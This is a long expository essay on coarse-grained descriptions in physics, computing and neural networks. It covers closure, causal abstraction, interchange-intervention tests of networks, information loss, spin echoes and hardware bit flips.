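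In the comment comparing natural abstractions with quantum branches, Riedel said that physicists often regard this predictability as the most important practical feature of hydrodynamic variables. Most other variables can't be predicted from their own current values alone, because they depend on many microscopic details. Riedel had looked through some of Wentworth's posts without finding this point. Jenner replied that Wentworth knew of similar ideas and, as far as Jenner could remember from a conversation, was deliberately doing something different.

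Riedel's criticism applies to the main definitions, since neither information at a distance nor natural latents require a summary to predict its own future. It doesn't apply to *Generalized Stat Mech*, in which Lorell and Wentworth derive a version of the second law of thermodynamics by assuming that each macrostate determines the next. They also assume that the microstate determines the macrostate and that no two microstates evolve into the same one. Suppose 100 microstates share a macrostate now. They evolve into 100 different microstates, all of which must share the same later macrostate, so the number of microstates consistent with the macrostate can't fall. The Boltzmann entropy is the logarithm of this number, so it can't fall either.

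The derivation fails when the macrostate isn't closed. One example is a Geiger counter, whose clicks make visible microscopic events that nobody could have predicted from the earlier macrostate. The derivation assumes closure but includes no method for finding variables that have it.

### Refining the variables until they predict themselves

Another reader answered Riedel by citing *What Is a Macrostate?*, a paper Shalizi and Moore began in 2000. It defines macrostates as states that an observer can work out from the available measurements and that form a Markov chain.

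The observer starts with quantities that are measurable and interesting, then groups together the measurement histories that predict the same future. These classes always form a Markov chain, and no coarser summary of past measurements predicts future ones as well. For a gas near equilibrium, the current pressure, volume and temperature already determine the class, so the observer can keep those variables as they are.

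Sometimes the classes also depend on history, which means a variable is missing. A piece of iron can respond differently to the same magnetic field depending on which fields it was exposed to before. Adding its current magnetisation to the description makes that history unnecessary. Similarly, the position of a particle moving at constant velocity doesn't predict its next position alone, but position and velocity together do. If the missing variable is hard to measure, the observer can use the history instead.

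In other cases the original variables include unnecessary detail. If someone measures the pressure and energy of a litre of gas once a year, at a fixed temperature and number of molecules, the small fluctuations in one reading don't help predict the next, so all the readings belong in one class. With much more frequent readings, those fluctuations could be worth recording. The right macrostates therefore depend on the interval between measurements.

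The full microstate is also closed, so Shalizi and Moore need a way to rank closed descriptions. Their measure, *predictive efficiency*, is the information that a description's present state gives about its future, divided by the information needed to specify that state. For a cubic centimetre of argon at a fixed temperature, pressure and number of atoms, they calculate that the energy has an entropy of 33.3 bits and gains 4.4 bits of new uncertainty each millisecond. The other 28.9 bits help predict the energy a millisecond later, so the efficiency is 0.87. The microstate has an entropy of 6.6 × 10^20 bits and loses half of its predictive value in a nanosecond, so its efficiency is only 0.5, even over a period a million times shorter.

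In the original three-state chain, merging a1 and a2 raises the efficiency from about 17% to 21%. The merged description predicts less in total, 0.15 bits per tick instead of 0.26, but the observer has to track much less.

Shalizi and Moore admit that their account doesn't explain why temperature is a good variable for almost everything, and they know of nobody who can explain it. Wentworth began with a similar question. Natural latents help explain why a single temperature works throughout one gas, but they don't yet explain why the same quantity is useful in systems made of completely different parts.

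### Closed levels from symmetry

Lumpability lets a scientist check a proposed grouping, but a system with even 100 microstates has far too many possible groupings to check them all. *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence* (Rosas, 2025) shows that symmetries can supply good candidates.

A symmetry of the dynamics is a way of relabelling the microstates that leaves every transition probability the same:

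$$P(g \cdot y|g \cdot x) = P(y|x),$$

where g · x is the state that x becomes after relabelling. If one groups together all the states that such relabellings turn into one another, the result is always closed. To see why, suppose a relabelling turns x into x′. It also shuffles the states within each group B without moving any of them out of it. The total probability of moving from x into B is therefore the same as the total from x′, which is the condition for lumpability.

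For example, the Ehrenfest model, a simple picture of diffusion, has n molecules in two connected chambers. At each step, a randomly chosen molecule moves to the other chamber with probability q. All the molecules behave alike, so swapping their labels doesn't change the probabilities of what happens next. Such swaps can turn one state into another exactly when both have the same number of molecules on the left. If 10 of 40 molecules are on the left and q is 1, the number on the left falls to 9 with probability 25% and rises to 11 with probability 75%, regardless of which ten they are.

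Tracking only the counts can take far less computation than tracking every microstate. With 40 molecules there are about 10^12 microstates but only 41 possible counts. Rosas considers an observer who receives a noisy reading of each molecule's position and updates a probability for every microstate. Rosas estimates that a supercomputer performing 10^18 operations per second would take about fourteen days for one such update, but only a few femtoseconds to update just the probabilities of the counts.

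The fourteen-day estimate is too high because it includes a jump between every pair of microstates. Each microstate has only 41 possible outcomes, and a program that skipped the rest would need around 50 microseconds. That is still more than a billion times as long as the shortcut takes, and the time roughly doubles with each extra molecule. The shortcut also makes the observer's estimate of the count less accurate, because it reduces each set of noisy readings to a single total.

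Rosas also tested the idea on a Hopfield network, a simple model of memory in which artificial neurons settle into one of several stored patterns. The network had 400 neurons and stored the letters G, J and R in every rotation and reflection. Groupings based on these symmetries predicted their own state 250 steps later much better than random groupings with the same number of classes. This agrees with the theory, but random groupings are a weak baseline.

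A grouping can be closed without any symmetry, as Rosas notes. In the original three-state chain, a1 stays put with probability 0.6 and a2 with probability 0.7, so swapping them changes the dynamics. Merging them still gives a closed description, because only the chance of moving to b matters, and it is the same for both. The bits on a chip are probably closed for a similar reason, since a gate turns slightly different voltages into nearly the same output. Symmetry therefore explains closure well for counts of identical molecules but much less well for machines.

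### How far a description falls short

Exact closure is rare. *Edge-based mean-field approximation of dynamics on networks* (2026) simplifies models of networks using groupings that have no exact rule of their own, which it calls *approximate lumping*. Anyone using such a grouping needs to know how large the error is.

Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining*, measure it by comparing two routes to a forecast. One can let the microstate evolve and then coarse-grain the result, or coarse-grain first and then apply the coarse rule. If f is the coarse-graining, K the microscopic dynamics and $K_M$ the coarse rule, the *closure defect* is

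$$\varepsilon = \sup_{p}\, d\big(f(Kp),\,K_M f(p)\big),$$

where d is a chosen measure of distance and p ranges over a chosen set of microstates or distributions. The defect is the largest disagreement between the two routes, and it is zero when closure is exact.

In the altered three-state chain, let the distance be the difference in the predicted probability of b. A coarse rule that gives 24% from A is wrong by 0.14 when the system is in a1 and by 0.16 when it is in a2, so its defect, the worst-case error, is 0.16. Changing the rule to 25% reduces the defect to 0.15, the lowest any such rule can achieve, although the 24% rule is better on average.

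The defect depends heavily on which starting distributions one includes. If the only one is the chain's long-run distribution, the 24% rule has a defect of zero, because its errors from a1 and a2 cancel out. A reported defect therefore means little unless the report also lists the starting distributions.

You also can't tell from the defect for a single tick how accurate a long forecast will be. Under the 24% rule, each tick shrinks any earlier error in the probability of b to 36% of its size and adds at most 0.16. The total error therefore never exceeds 0.16/(1 − 0.36) = 0.25, however long the forecast. But in weather forecasting the coarse variables are chaotic, and a small error in today's winds can grow until the forecast is useless.

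Merging every microstate into one also gives a defect of zero, so Liu and Zhang treat a small defect as a condition that a coarse description should meet, not as evidence that the description is good. They also require the description to improve on the microscopic one in some respect, such as predictive efficiency. Users of the framework choose that respect, so if they disagree about which one matters, the framework can't settle which of two closed descriptions is better.

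### Choosing between closure and natural latents

Closure is the better test for someone who wants to forecast or simulate a system. Rosas and colleagues mention models of refugee movements, which aim to predict how many people will be at each camp. Under certain conditions, the numbers at each location are closed. A program can then simulate just those numbers, and the computation required depends mainly on the number of locations rather than the number of people.

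The natural latent test is better for finding concepts that different observers can learn from different parts of a system and translate into one another's terms. The parity of the ring of cells predicts itself perfectly but would be useless as such a concept. The letter on the two wires would work, even though nobody who sees only the wires can predict the next letter.

A scientist who wants both shared concepts and laws relating them probably has to use both tests. For example, in a room with a radiator at one end, the temperature near the window is approximately a natural latent over small neighbouring chunks of air, but it isn't closed, because heat arrives from elsewhere. Following Shalizi and Moore, the scientist would notice that past temperatures near the window help predict future ones even when the current one is known, and would look for the missing variables. Adding the radiator's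 setting and the temperatures and air currents in the rest of the room would make the description much closer to closed.

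## Testing the coarse description under intervention

Suppose two distant wires on a chip always carry the same bit. In one design, a single gate drives both wires. In another, the first wire drives the second. The voltages can have the same joint distribution in both designs. The bit is then an equally good natural latent in each, and someone who only watches the chip makes the same predictions either way. But if an engineer forces the first wire to 1, the second wire changes only if the first one drives it, so anyone who wants to repair or control the chip needs to know which design it has.

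An *intervention*, written do(X = x), forces a variable X to take a chosen value x. *Causal abstraction* requires a coarse description to be correct about the effects of interventions as well as about observations. None of the earlier tests requires this, including causal closure, which compares forecasts despite its name.

### Two routes to the same answer

In *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017) defined precisely when two such models are causally consistent. A structural equation model has one equation per variable, which calculates that variable from others and some noise. The intervention do(X = x) replaces the equation for X with X = x and leaves the other equations unchanged.

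Let τ be the map from low-level states to high-level states, and let ω match each low-level intervention i with a high-level one. The high-level model is an *exact transformation* of the low-level model if

$$P^{\,i}_{\tau(X)} = P_Y^{\,do(\omega(i))} \quad \text{for every allowed intervention } i.$$

Intervening on the detailed system and then summarising the result must give the same probabilities as summarising the intervention and carrying it out in the high-level model.

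Every high-level intervention also needs at least one low-level counterpart, so that someone could physically carry it out. ω must also preserve the order in which people can combine interventions. Suppose Y = X₁ + X₂, where X₁ is normally 1 and X₂ is noise. Forcing X₂ to 0 makes Y equal 1, and then forcing X₁ to 0 as well makes Y equal 0. A modeller who translates these steps as do(Y = 1) and do(Y = 0) gets the probabilities right but makes two compatible actions look contradictory.

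A description that is exact for a short list of allowed interventions may fail for a longer one. Rubenstein and colleagues describe a room with a window and two light bulbs, where someone can remove the bulbs but can't reach the switch or cover the window. A model of this room needs to cover only the removal of bulbs.

Beckers and Halpern proposed a stricter definition in 2019, which Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) restate in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. It derives ω from τ instead of letting the modeller choose ω. A low-level intervention corresponds to a high-level one only if summarising the states it allows gives exactly the states that the high-level intervention allows. Forcing a wire to 0.5 volts corresponds to no bit, so a logical description does not cover that intervention.

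Beckers and Halpern also defined a *constructive* abstraction, which divides the low-level variables into separate blocks, one for each high-level variable, plus a block of leftovers. The blocks matter because they show where each high-level variable is in the low-level model. As *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out, two models can agree under every intervention without anyone knowing this. On a chip, the block for a logical bit is the voltages along one wire.

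The definition fits Wentworth's original one if the queries include questions about the effect of forcing a variable to a new value. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) similarly treats causal abstraction as a translation between two models used to answer queries.

### Setting the inputs of a NAND gate

An engineer can test the coarse description of a NAND gate on the one-volt chip by comparing two routes to its output, with the same thresholds of 0.3 volts for a 0 and 0.7 volts for a 1. The low-level route is to set the inputs to, say, 0.75 and 0.9 volts, wait for the gate to settle and measure the output. The high-level route is to read both inputs as 1 and look up the answer, which is 0. The two routes agree if the measured output is below 0.3 volts. The whole description passes only if they agree for all permitted voltages and all four combinations of bits.

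The gate also needs to be tested with inputs that aren't exactly zero or one volt. Suppose the output is $1/(1 + (v/0.5)^k)$ volts, where v is the lower of the two input voltages and k measures how sharply the gate switches.

| Input voltages | Correct output bit | Sharp gate (k = 10) | Gradual gate (k = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 1.0 | 0 | 0.001 volts | 0.20 volts |
| 0.7 and 0.7 | 0 | 0.03 volts | 0.34 volts |
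| 0.3 and 1.0 | 1 | 0.99 volts | 0.74 volts |
| 0 and 1.0 | 1 | 1.0 volts | 1.0 volts |

The gradual gate works with perfect inputs but turns two weak 1s into 0.34 volts, which is neither a 0 nor a 1. Bits describe the sharp gate well across the whole permitted range, but they describe the gradual gate well only if every input meant to be a 1 stays above about 0.76 volts.

### Ambiguous interventions

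Total blood cholesterol is the sum of two types, LDL and HDL. On the standard account, LDL raises the risk of heart disease and HDL lowers it, so the effect of a diet that changes total cholesterol depends on which type it changes. Doctors once thought that total cholesterol was an important variable in determining the risk, but Rubenstein and colleagues recount that experiments using diets to change it reached opposite conclusions about its effect.

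*Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) reduces the case to an equation in which the two types of cholesterol have equal and opposite effects. Written in terms of risk, the equation is R = L − H + noise, where L is LDL and H is HDL. Suppose a patient has an LDL of 130 and an HDL of 50, so the total is 180 and the average risk score is 80. A diet that brings the total to 200 by raising LDL increases the average score to 100, while one that reaches the same total by raising HDL lowers it to 60. The intervention do(total = 200) is *ambiguous* because its effect depends on how the total is split between LDL and HDL, which the high-level description leaves out.

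Total cholesterol could be a good predictor in a population where most of the variation comes from LDL. Drugs that raise HDL have mostly failed to prevent heart attacks, so HDL may not be protective. But the ambiguity would remain even if HDL had no effect, because the two diets would still give different scores.

A sum or average can be a good cause if its parts have equal effects. Rubenstein and colleagues prove a version of this for linear models. For example, suppose one heater warms two rooms by 0.3 and 0.5 degrees per unit of power, and another warms them by 0.6 and 0.2 degrees. Each heater adds 0.8 degrees in total per unit, so ten units raise the average temperature of the rooms by 4 degrees no matter how the heaters share the power. If one heater added 1.2 degrees in total per unit, the split would matter, as it does for cholesterol.

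Setting the volume of a gas can also be ambiguous. Suppose someone doubles the volume of the box of helium, which starts at 300 kelvin in 25 litres. If they remove a partition and let the gas rush into an empty chamber, the atoms lose no energy, and the gas settles at 300 kelvin and about 50,000 pascals. If they slowly pull out an insulated piston instead, the gas does work on the piston and cools to about 189 kelvin, at about 31,000 pascals. McKenzie describes the reverse case, in which slowly pushing the piston in raises the molecules' average energy. An instruction to set the volume is unambiguous if it also specifies the energy.

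An enormous number of microstates fit an intervention that sets only coarse variables. Wentworth pointed out that fluid dynamics doesn't hold if someone pushes all the molecules in a small cell of space into one corner. The cell could have the same density, momentum and energy as before, but the gas would burst out of the corner instead of flowing as the equations predict. Fluid dynamics would therefore fail a test that required a coarse description to work for every compatible microstate.

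Wentworth's remedy is to choose the microstate at random from those compatible with the high-level intervention. A cube of helium one micrometre across holds 24 million atoms, and the chance that they are all in a particular eighth of the cube is about one in 10^22,000,000, so a random choice will never produce that arrangement in practice.

Wentworth also mentions the option of choosing microstates to reflect the machine doing the intervening. This is probably better for engineers, since real machines don't produce random microstates. A fast piston, for instance, first compresses the gas right in front of it. Software can often meet the stricter standard that fluids fail. A sorting function has to return a sorted list for every input, and the programmer can choose any steps that achieve this.

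### Scoring descriptions by random interventions

Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, used this kind of sampling to define a score, the *causal abstraction error*. In one version, a program picks a high-level intervention at random, then a compatible low-level one, and measures how much the two models' results differ. The score is the average difference over many such trials. Some earlier measures used the worst case instead, so they would count the gas in the corner against fluid dynamics, however unlikely it is.

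The program also disturbs the low-level variables that the description ignores. In one test, a circuit outputs 1 if the bit m is 1 or if exactly one of two other bits, a and b, is 1. Normally a and b are equal, so the output always matches m, and a description that omits a and b predicts it correctly. The description fails when a is forced to 1 while b stays 0, because the output is then 1 even if m is 0.

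Méloux and colleagues compared more than thirty measures on ten simulated systems, including transistor voltages described as logic gates and gas particles described by a gas law. Only causal measures reliably separated correct descriptions from broken ones. In six further tests, only the two versions of the new score that involve disturbing the ignored variables detected every error.

One of the six uses a variable x that separately determines m = 2x + 1 and y = 3x + 2. In a false model, m determines y by the rule y = 1.5m + 0.5, which fits every observation. When x is 1, m is 3 and y is 5. If someone forces m to 5, y stays at 5, but the false model predicts 8.

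The researchers designed these six errors to be invisible without the right intervention, so it's not surprising that measures based on observation alone missed some of them. Several causal measures missed some too, which is more informative. About 30 random interventions were enough to detect most of the broken descriptions, but rarer errors take more. If a description is wrong for 1% of interventions, it takes about 300 to have a 95% chance of catching the error.

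The score applies only to a description that someone has already proposed. Finding one is harder, even with complete access to the system. In a 2017 study cited by Méloux and colleagues, Jonas and Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a fully observable microprocessor and failed to recover its high-level organisation.

### Can a coarse level carry more causal information?

Erik Hoel, Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi made the stronger claim that coarse descriptions can have more causal power than the systems they summarise. They measured this power by *effective information*, the mutual information between a system's present state and its next state when someone sets the present state at random, with every state equally likely.

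Suppose a system has four states. Each of the first three leads to any of those three with equal probability, and the fourth always leads to itself. If someone sets the present state uniformly at random, all four next states are equally likely, which gives 2 bits of uncertainty. Knowing the present state leaves log₂3 = 1.585 bits of uncertainty if it is one of the first three, which happens three-quarters of the time, and none if it is the fourth. The average is 1.19 bits, so the effective information is 2 − 1.19 = 0.81 bits.

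Merging the first three states into one, A, leaves two high-level states, each of which always leads to itself. If someone sets the high-level state at random, the next state has 1 bit of uncertainty, and knowing the present state removes all of it. The effective information is therefore 1 bit, so the high-level description seems to carry more causal information than the low-level one.

One reply is that the two calculations use different interventions. Choosing among the four states with equal probability puts the system in the fourth state 25% of the time, while choosing between the two coarse states with equal probability puts it there 50% of the time. Using the same interventions at both levels removes the difference.

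| How often the intervention selects the fourth state | Low-level information | High-level information |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.81 bits | 0.81 bits |
| 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit |

In the second row, each of the first three states has a probability of one-sixth. The next state then has 1.79 bits of uncertainty. Knowing the present state reduces this to 0.79 bits, so the present state gives exactly 1 bit of information about the next.

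In this comparison, the high-level present and next states can never share more information than the low-level ones do, because they are functions of them. Here, the most that the present and next states can share at either level is one bit, whichever interventions are chosen.

This reply seems right to me as a matter of arithmetic, but it leaves Hoel and colleagues with a weaker and still useful point.

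Merging the three states loses no information relevant to the next high-level state. An experimenter who tries every state equally often will learn more from the two resulting states than from the original four.

Choosing a description by its effective information is also risky. Suppose one of the three mixing states now moves to the fourth state 10% of the time. The merged description is no longer closed, and forcing the system into A is now ambiguous because the result depends on which of the three states one uses. But if one averages over the three, the merged description still has 0.89 bits of effective information, against 0.73 for the full one. Liu and Zhang note that the original method picks the grouping with the highest score without counting this kind of error. Later versions also require the high-level states to predict the low-level ones to a given accuracy.

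### Swapping activations in neural networks

Researchers use causal abstraction to test whether a neural network carries out a particular algorithm. Networks are convenient to test because researchers can record and change any of their *activations*, the numbers a network computes between input and output.

Suppose the proposed algorithm for adding two-digit numbers uses a variable that records whether to carry a 1. The sum 27 + 64 = 91 needs a carry, and 18 + 11 = 29 doesn't. A researcher runs the network on both sums, copies the activations thought to represent the carry from the second run into the first, and lets the first run continue. If the network uses the algorithm, it should now answer 81. The proportion of such swaps after which the network gives the algorithm's answer is the *interchange intervention accuracy*.

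The carry may not be stored in particular neurons, so researchers usually train a reversible map that converts the activations into new coordinates. They swap one or more of these coordinates and convert the result back into activations. Most researchers allow only rotations or other linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the map to be linear.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that without such a limit, almost any network fits almost any algorithm. Their theorem assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, the network solves the task, and it has enough neurons to match the algorithm's steps. It also assumes that every layer distinguishes all the inputs and can lead to every output.

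The map in the proof is essentially a lookup table. Because each input produces a different pattern of activations, the map can give each pattern whatever label the algorithm requires. After a swap, it can convert the new combination of labels into any pattern that makes the network output the required answer. A match obtained this way is uninformative, just as it would be if the queries were chosen after seeing the summary.

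The problem also appears in practice. In one task, a language model reads that Juana and Kristi found a mango and that Kristi gave it to someone, and has to answer "Juana". With a flexible enough map, the swaps matched the proposed algorithm 100% of the time even in untrained models with random weights. Linear maps came close to 100% only in a fully trained model.

The flexible maps did much worse on names that were absent from the training data, which suggests that they had partly memorised the training names. The theorem guarantees only that a suitable map exists, not that one can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs, so testing on new kinds of input is a useful safeguard.

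Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Parasite Features* that restricting the map to linear functions doesn't fully solve the problem either. Suppose one direction in a network's activations separates sentences about men from sentences about women, and an unrelated direction makes the next verb singular or plural. A linear map can combine the two into one coordinate. Copying that coordinate from a sentence about a woman then also pushes the network towards a plural verb. The swaps succeed as though the network used gender to choose between "is" and "are", although gender doesn't determine that choice in English.

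They found a map of this kind in a small language model, and a more worrying one for the carry in Llama 3.1 8B. A researcher might reasonably expect to find a carry, and the swaps worked well. But deleting the two dimensions that the map used only reduced the model's accuracy at addition from 99.1% to 98.8%. Other parts of the model may have compensated, but it probably wasn't relying on those dimensions to add. Passing the swap test is therefore necessary but not sufficient to show that a network uses an algorithm.

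Méloux and colleagues suggest three further restrictions: assigning each low-level variable to at most one high-level variable, disturbing the variables left out, and intervening on several variables at once. They acknowledge that a sufficiently contrived map could still pass.

### Constraining the map for a physical system

An unrestricted map could make a box of gas appear to do arithmetic. Someone could assign a different starting microstate to every pair of numbers up to 100 and let the gas evolve for a second. If the box is isolated and follows exact classical laws, each starting microstate leads to a different final one, so a table could label each final microstate with the correct sum. Setting the gas to the microstate for 4 and 3 would then always produce a state labelled 7, but only because the person who wrote the table had already added the numbers.

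The map from voltages to bits in a computer chip doesn't allow this. The same two thresholds apply to billions of wires, engineers chose them before anyone ran a particular program, and each bit depends only on the voltage of its own wire. A physicist can impose similar limits by fixing the map before the test, using the same simple rule throughout the system, and checking the map on microstates that weren't used to choose it.

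The natural latent conditions provide another constraint. The label in the gas table fails the redundancy test because it depends on the exact state of the whole box, so one can't recover it from separate chunks of gas. Temperature passes the test approximately. There is still no agreed limit on how complicated a map may be. Sutter, Minder and colleagues found no principled way to trade a map's complexity against its accuracy, and a limit strict enough to exclude every lookup table might also exclude some real high-level variables that a system stores in a complicated form.

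## Measuring what was discarded and when it matters

The information that a coarse description discards is the uncertainty about the microstate that remains once one knows the macrostate:

$$H(\text{microstate}|\text{macrostate}) = H(\text{microstate}) - H(\text{macrostate}).$$

The information discarded is the microstate's entropy minus the macrostate's, because the macrostate is a function of the microstate. For the four coin tosses, this is 4 − 2.03 = 1.97 bits.

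### Counting bits on a wire and in a gas

Suppose a wire is equally likely to be at 0 or 1 volt, with Gaussian noise of 0.1 volts, and a meter reads it to the nearest millivolt. The entropy of the noise is

$$\log_2\frac{0.1\sqrt{2\pi e}}{0.001} = \log_2 413 \approx 8.7 \text{ bits},$$

the same as for a choice among 413 equally likely readings. The choice between the two levels adds 1 bit, so the reading holds about 9.7 bits. The logical description keeps 1 of these and drops 8.7.

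This number depends partly on the meter. A meter that reads to a tenth of a millivolt adds another 3.3 bits to the loss, although the wire is the same. The count for a gas is more definite, because quantum mechanics limits how finely its microstates can differ.

Chemists tabulate the entropy of a gas in joules per kelvin per mole. The figure for helium at room temperature and pressure is 126.15, according to the University of Sheffield's *Helium*. To convert it to bits per atom, divide by the gas constant times the natural logarithm of 2:

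$$\frac{126.15}{8.314 \times 0.693} \approx 21.9 \text{ bits per atom}.$$

At 22 missing bits per atom, the description of a mole leaves out about 1.3 × 10^25 bits, enough to fill more than a trillion one-terabyte drives. Writing the energy, particle count and volume to ten digits each takes only about 100 bits. Learning which half of the box each atom is in would supply just one of the 22 bits missing for that atom.

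The count also depends on the description used. Balian, in *Information in statistical physics*, defines the *relevant entropy* of any set of variables as the information missing when one knows only those variables. Boltzmann's description of a dilute gas gives the number of atoms at each place and velocity, so it is missing less information than a fluid description, which gives only the hydrodynamic variables. Boltzmann's description still omits the correlations that collisions create between atoms.

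### A large loss can be harmless

The number of bits lost doesn't show whether the loss matters. For example, summarising the wire by the last digit of its reading in millivolts keeps 3.3 bits, more than three times as many as the logical description, but doesn't help predict what the next gate will do.

For a query Q, the relevant loss is $I(\text{microstate};Q|\text{macrostate})$, the information about the answer that is in the microstate but not in the macrostate. The loss is nearly zero when the query is the next gate's output bit and the gate switches sharply, but it is a full bit when the query is whether the voltage is above or below its nominal level.

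Rizi (2025), in *What is emergence, after all?*, compares coarse-graining to lossy data compression, in which someone chooses how to measure distortion and how much to allow before looking for a good summary. The comparison is apt because a compressed photograph may lack 90% of the original data and still look perfect, but an astronomer measuring faint stars might need the data that was removed.

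Information can also be lost in different senses. It may be irrelevant to the queries, like the exact voltages in the adder when someone wants only the sum. It may have spread so widely through the system that nobody can use it. Or it may still be intact but take too much computation to extract.

### Order that comes back

An isolated system that follows exact physical laws never loses information about its past. *Hamiltonian* laws are the standard equations of this kind. *Hamiltonian Heat Baths, Coarse-Graining and Irreversibility* (2025) notes that under them the entropy of the full probability distribution stays constant, while coarse-grained versions of it rise. The information moves from the variables people track into those they don't. It hardly ever returns, but physicists have brought it back in *spin echo* experiments on atomic nuclei.

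Balian describes the oldest version, which Hahn discovered. Many nuclei behave like tiny magnets. An experimenter puts a liquid in a strong magnetic field and uses a pulse to point all its nuclei the same way, at right angles to the field. They begin to rotate together, but the field isn't quite uniform, so some rotate faster than others. Their directions fan out until they cancel, and the total magnetisation, which is all that the instruments detect, falls to zero.

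A second pulse then flips every nucleus about the starting direction, which puts the fast ones as far behind as they were ahead. For example, a nucleus that gains 10 degrees per millisecond on the average is 90 degrees ahead after 9 milliseconds. The pulse puts it 90 degrees behind, and it catches up 9 milliseconds later. The slow nuclei, which the pulse puts ahead, fall back into line over the same time. After 18 milliseconds all the nuclei point the same way again, and the magnetisation returns.

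Hydrogen nuclei have two spin states, so someone who tracks only the magnetisation is missing no information at the start, one bit per nucleus once the magnetisation has vanished, and none again at the echo. The order survived in the relation between each nucleus's direction and the field strength at its location.

Balian admits that this order wasn't very deeply hidden. A harder experiment uses solids, where nuclei flip one another in pairs, much as atoms in a gas collide. The order spreads into correlations among many nuclei at once. A sequence of pulses and oscillating fields called a "magic sandwich" makes these interactions run backwards at half speed, so undoing 100 microseconds of decay takes 200. Doing the same for a gas would mean reversing the velocity of every atom, and because the motion is chaotic, even a small error in the reversal would ruin the result.

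Ridderbos and Redhead argued in 1998 that coarse-graining cannot explain the echo. In their calculation the coarse-grained entropy is still at its maximum when the echo occurs, which makes the echo a miracle. *A Field Guide to Recent Work on the Foundations of Statistical Mechanics* (2008) answers that they got this result because they coarse-grained the distribution before letting it evolve, which removed the correlations before the second pulse. If one lets the exact distribution evolve and coarse-grains it only at the end, the order can return. This answer seems right. Liu and Zhang compare the same two procedures when they measure closure, and for a spin echo the two give completely different results.

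Magnetisation is therefore a poor macrostate for the spin echo. A liquid whose nuclear spins have just fanned out and one that was never magnetised both have zero magnetisation, but the same pulse produces an echo only in the first. *Consistent thermodynamics for spin echoes* (2010) defines macrostates that include the molecules' positions and motion as well as their spins, and the entropy then never falls. Balian's general rule is that if lost order flows back into the tracked variables, they were the wrong variables to track.

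Balian's exact equation for the coarse variables shows when the rule is satisfied. One part depends on their present values and the other on their whole past, because the past still affects the discarded variables. A physicist can neglect all but the very recent past if these effects fade much faster than the tracked variables change. In helium at room pressure, a collision lasts about 0.2 picoseconds, and an atom travels for several hundred times as long before its next collision. This is why Boltzmann's equation for a dilute gas depends only on the present values.

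### Information that costs too much to extract

Chan, Lang and Jenner gave an example in which a summary loses no information and is still useless. Their example uses a *one-way permutation*, a reversible scrambling of a string of bits that is quick to calculate but impractically slow to undo. Nobody has proved that such functions exist, though much of cryptography relies on functions that appear to be one-way.

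Let X be a random string of 128 bits and f(X) its scrambled version. Their mutual information is the full 128 bits, so $H(X|f(X))$, the measure of discarded information, is zero. But if the only way to recover X from f(X) is to try one string after another, a machine testing 10^18 strings per second could need ten trillion years, so in practice X is entirely lost to anyone who needs it.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, measure information relative to a limit on computing time. Among all programs that run within the limit, they pick the one that minimises its own length plus the average number of bits needed to record the data with its help. That average is the *time-bounded entropy*, which measures what still looks random to someone with that much computing time. If a secure generator stretches 128 random bits into a million, the ordinary entropy of its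 output is 128 bits, but the time-bounded entropy is close to a million.

With ordinary entropy, the total uncertainty is the same whether one predicts X and then f(X), or f(X) and then X. Finzi and colleagues proved that with time-bounded entropy, the total is larger when f(X) is predicted first, if f is a one-way permutation. They guarantee only a modest gap, one that grows faster than the logarithm of the string's length.

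They also tested a rule for updating a row of cells that each contain 0 or 1, which researchers believe is hard to reverse. A neural network learned to predict the row after eight steps as accurately as possible, but when it had to predict the starting row from the later one, it always fell short of the best possible accuracy. In another test, they hid some of the 32 starting cells and had a network predict the row four steps later. The computation needed to reach the best possible predictions grew exponentially with the number of hidden cells, as it would if the network had to consider every way of filling them in.

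Limited computing power can also make a coarse description more complicated than the exact one. The complete rules of the Game of Life fit in a few lines, and someone with enough computing power could run them. Someone with less has to learn about gliders (small patterns that travel across the grid) and what happens when they collide.

A new question can make irrelevant information relevant, as the astronomer's question about the photograph does. Recovering dispersed information takes better physical control, such as the magic sandwich pulse sequence. A secret key or a faster algorithm would be enough to recover a scrambled string.

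### When bits stop being enough

With 0.1 volts of noise, about one in 740 readings of a wire's voltage falls between 0.3 and 0.7 volts, which counts as neither 0 nor 1. This is usually harmless because the next gate restores the voltage.

A more serious problem occurs if a storage circuit samples a signal while it is changing. The circuit can hover near half a volt, like a ball balanced on a ridge, before settling on 0 or 1. Suppose the chance that it is still unsettled halves every 20 picoseconds. After a nanosecond the chance is about one in 10^15, so designers allow extra time before anything uses the result. If they don't, two gates on the same wire may read different bits. An engineer can look for this by comparing the two readings.

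Radiation can flip a correctly stored bit. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark suddenly lost altitude, and several people went to hospital after it landed in Florida. SDNA's *«Σταματήστε αμέσως τις πτήσεις»* reports that Airbus's analysis found that intense solar radiation could corrupt data needed by the flight controls. About 6,000 aircraft needed changes, and for roughly two-thirds of them the airlines only had to restore an earlier software version.

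University of Surrey researchers used modelling to estimate that a kind of memory chip used in flight equipment normally suffers a flipped bit about once every 200 hours in the air, according to 24tv.ua's *Представляют ли экстремальные солнечные бури угрозу для самолетов и их пассажиров*. They estimated that a bit would flip every five minutes at the peak of the strongest solar storm measured by instruments.

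Error rates measured in data centres include faults of every kind. *RangeGuard* (2026) cites a study of 100,000 ByteDance servers that found an average of 0.07 errors per memory device per month. Huawei found 35 per month in a faster type of memory stacked beside the processor. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different hardware, but it shows that there is no single error rate for a bit.

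Most memory systems store extra check bits that can correct a single flipped bit in a group. This keeps the logical description accurate as long as errors are rare and independent, but a fault in circuitry that many cells share can flip several bits at once and defeat the correction. When Meta trained a language model on 16,384 processors for 54 days, uncorrectable memory errors interrupted the work 72 times, or once every 18 hours on average. At that rate, a single processor would average about 34 years between such errors, so a description that almost always holds for one processor can fail daily across a large group.

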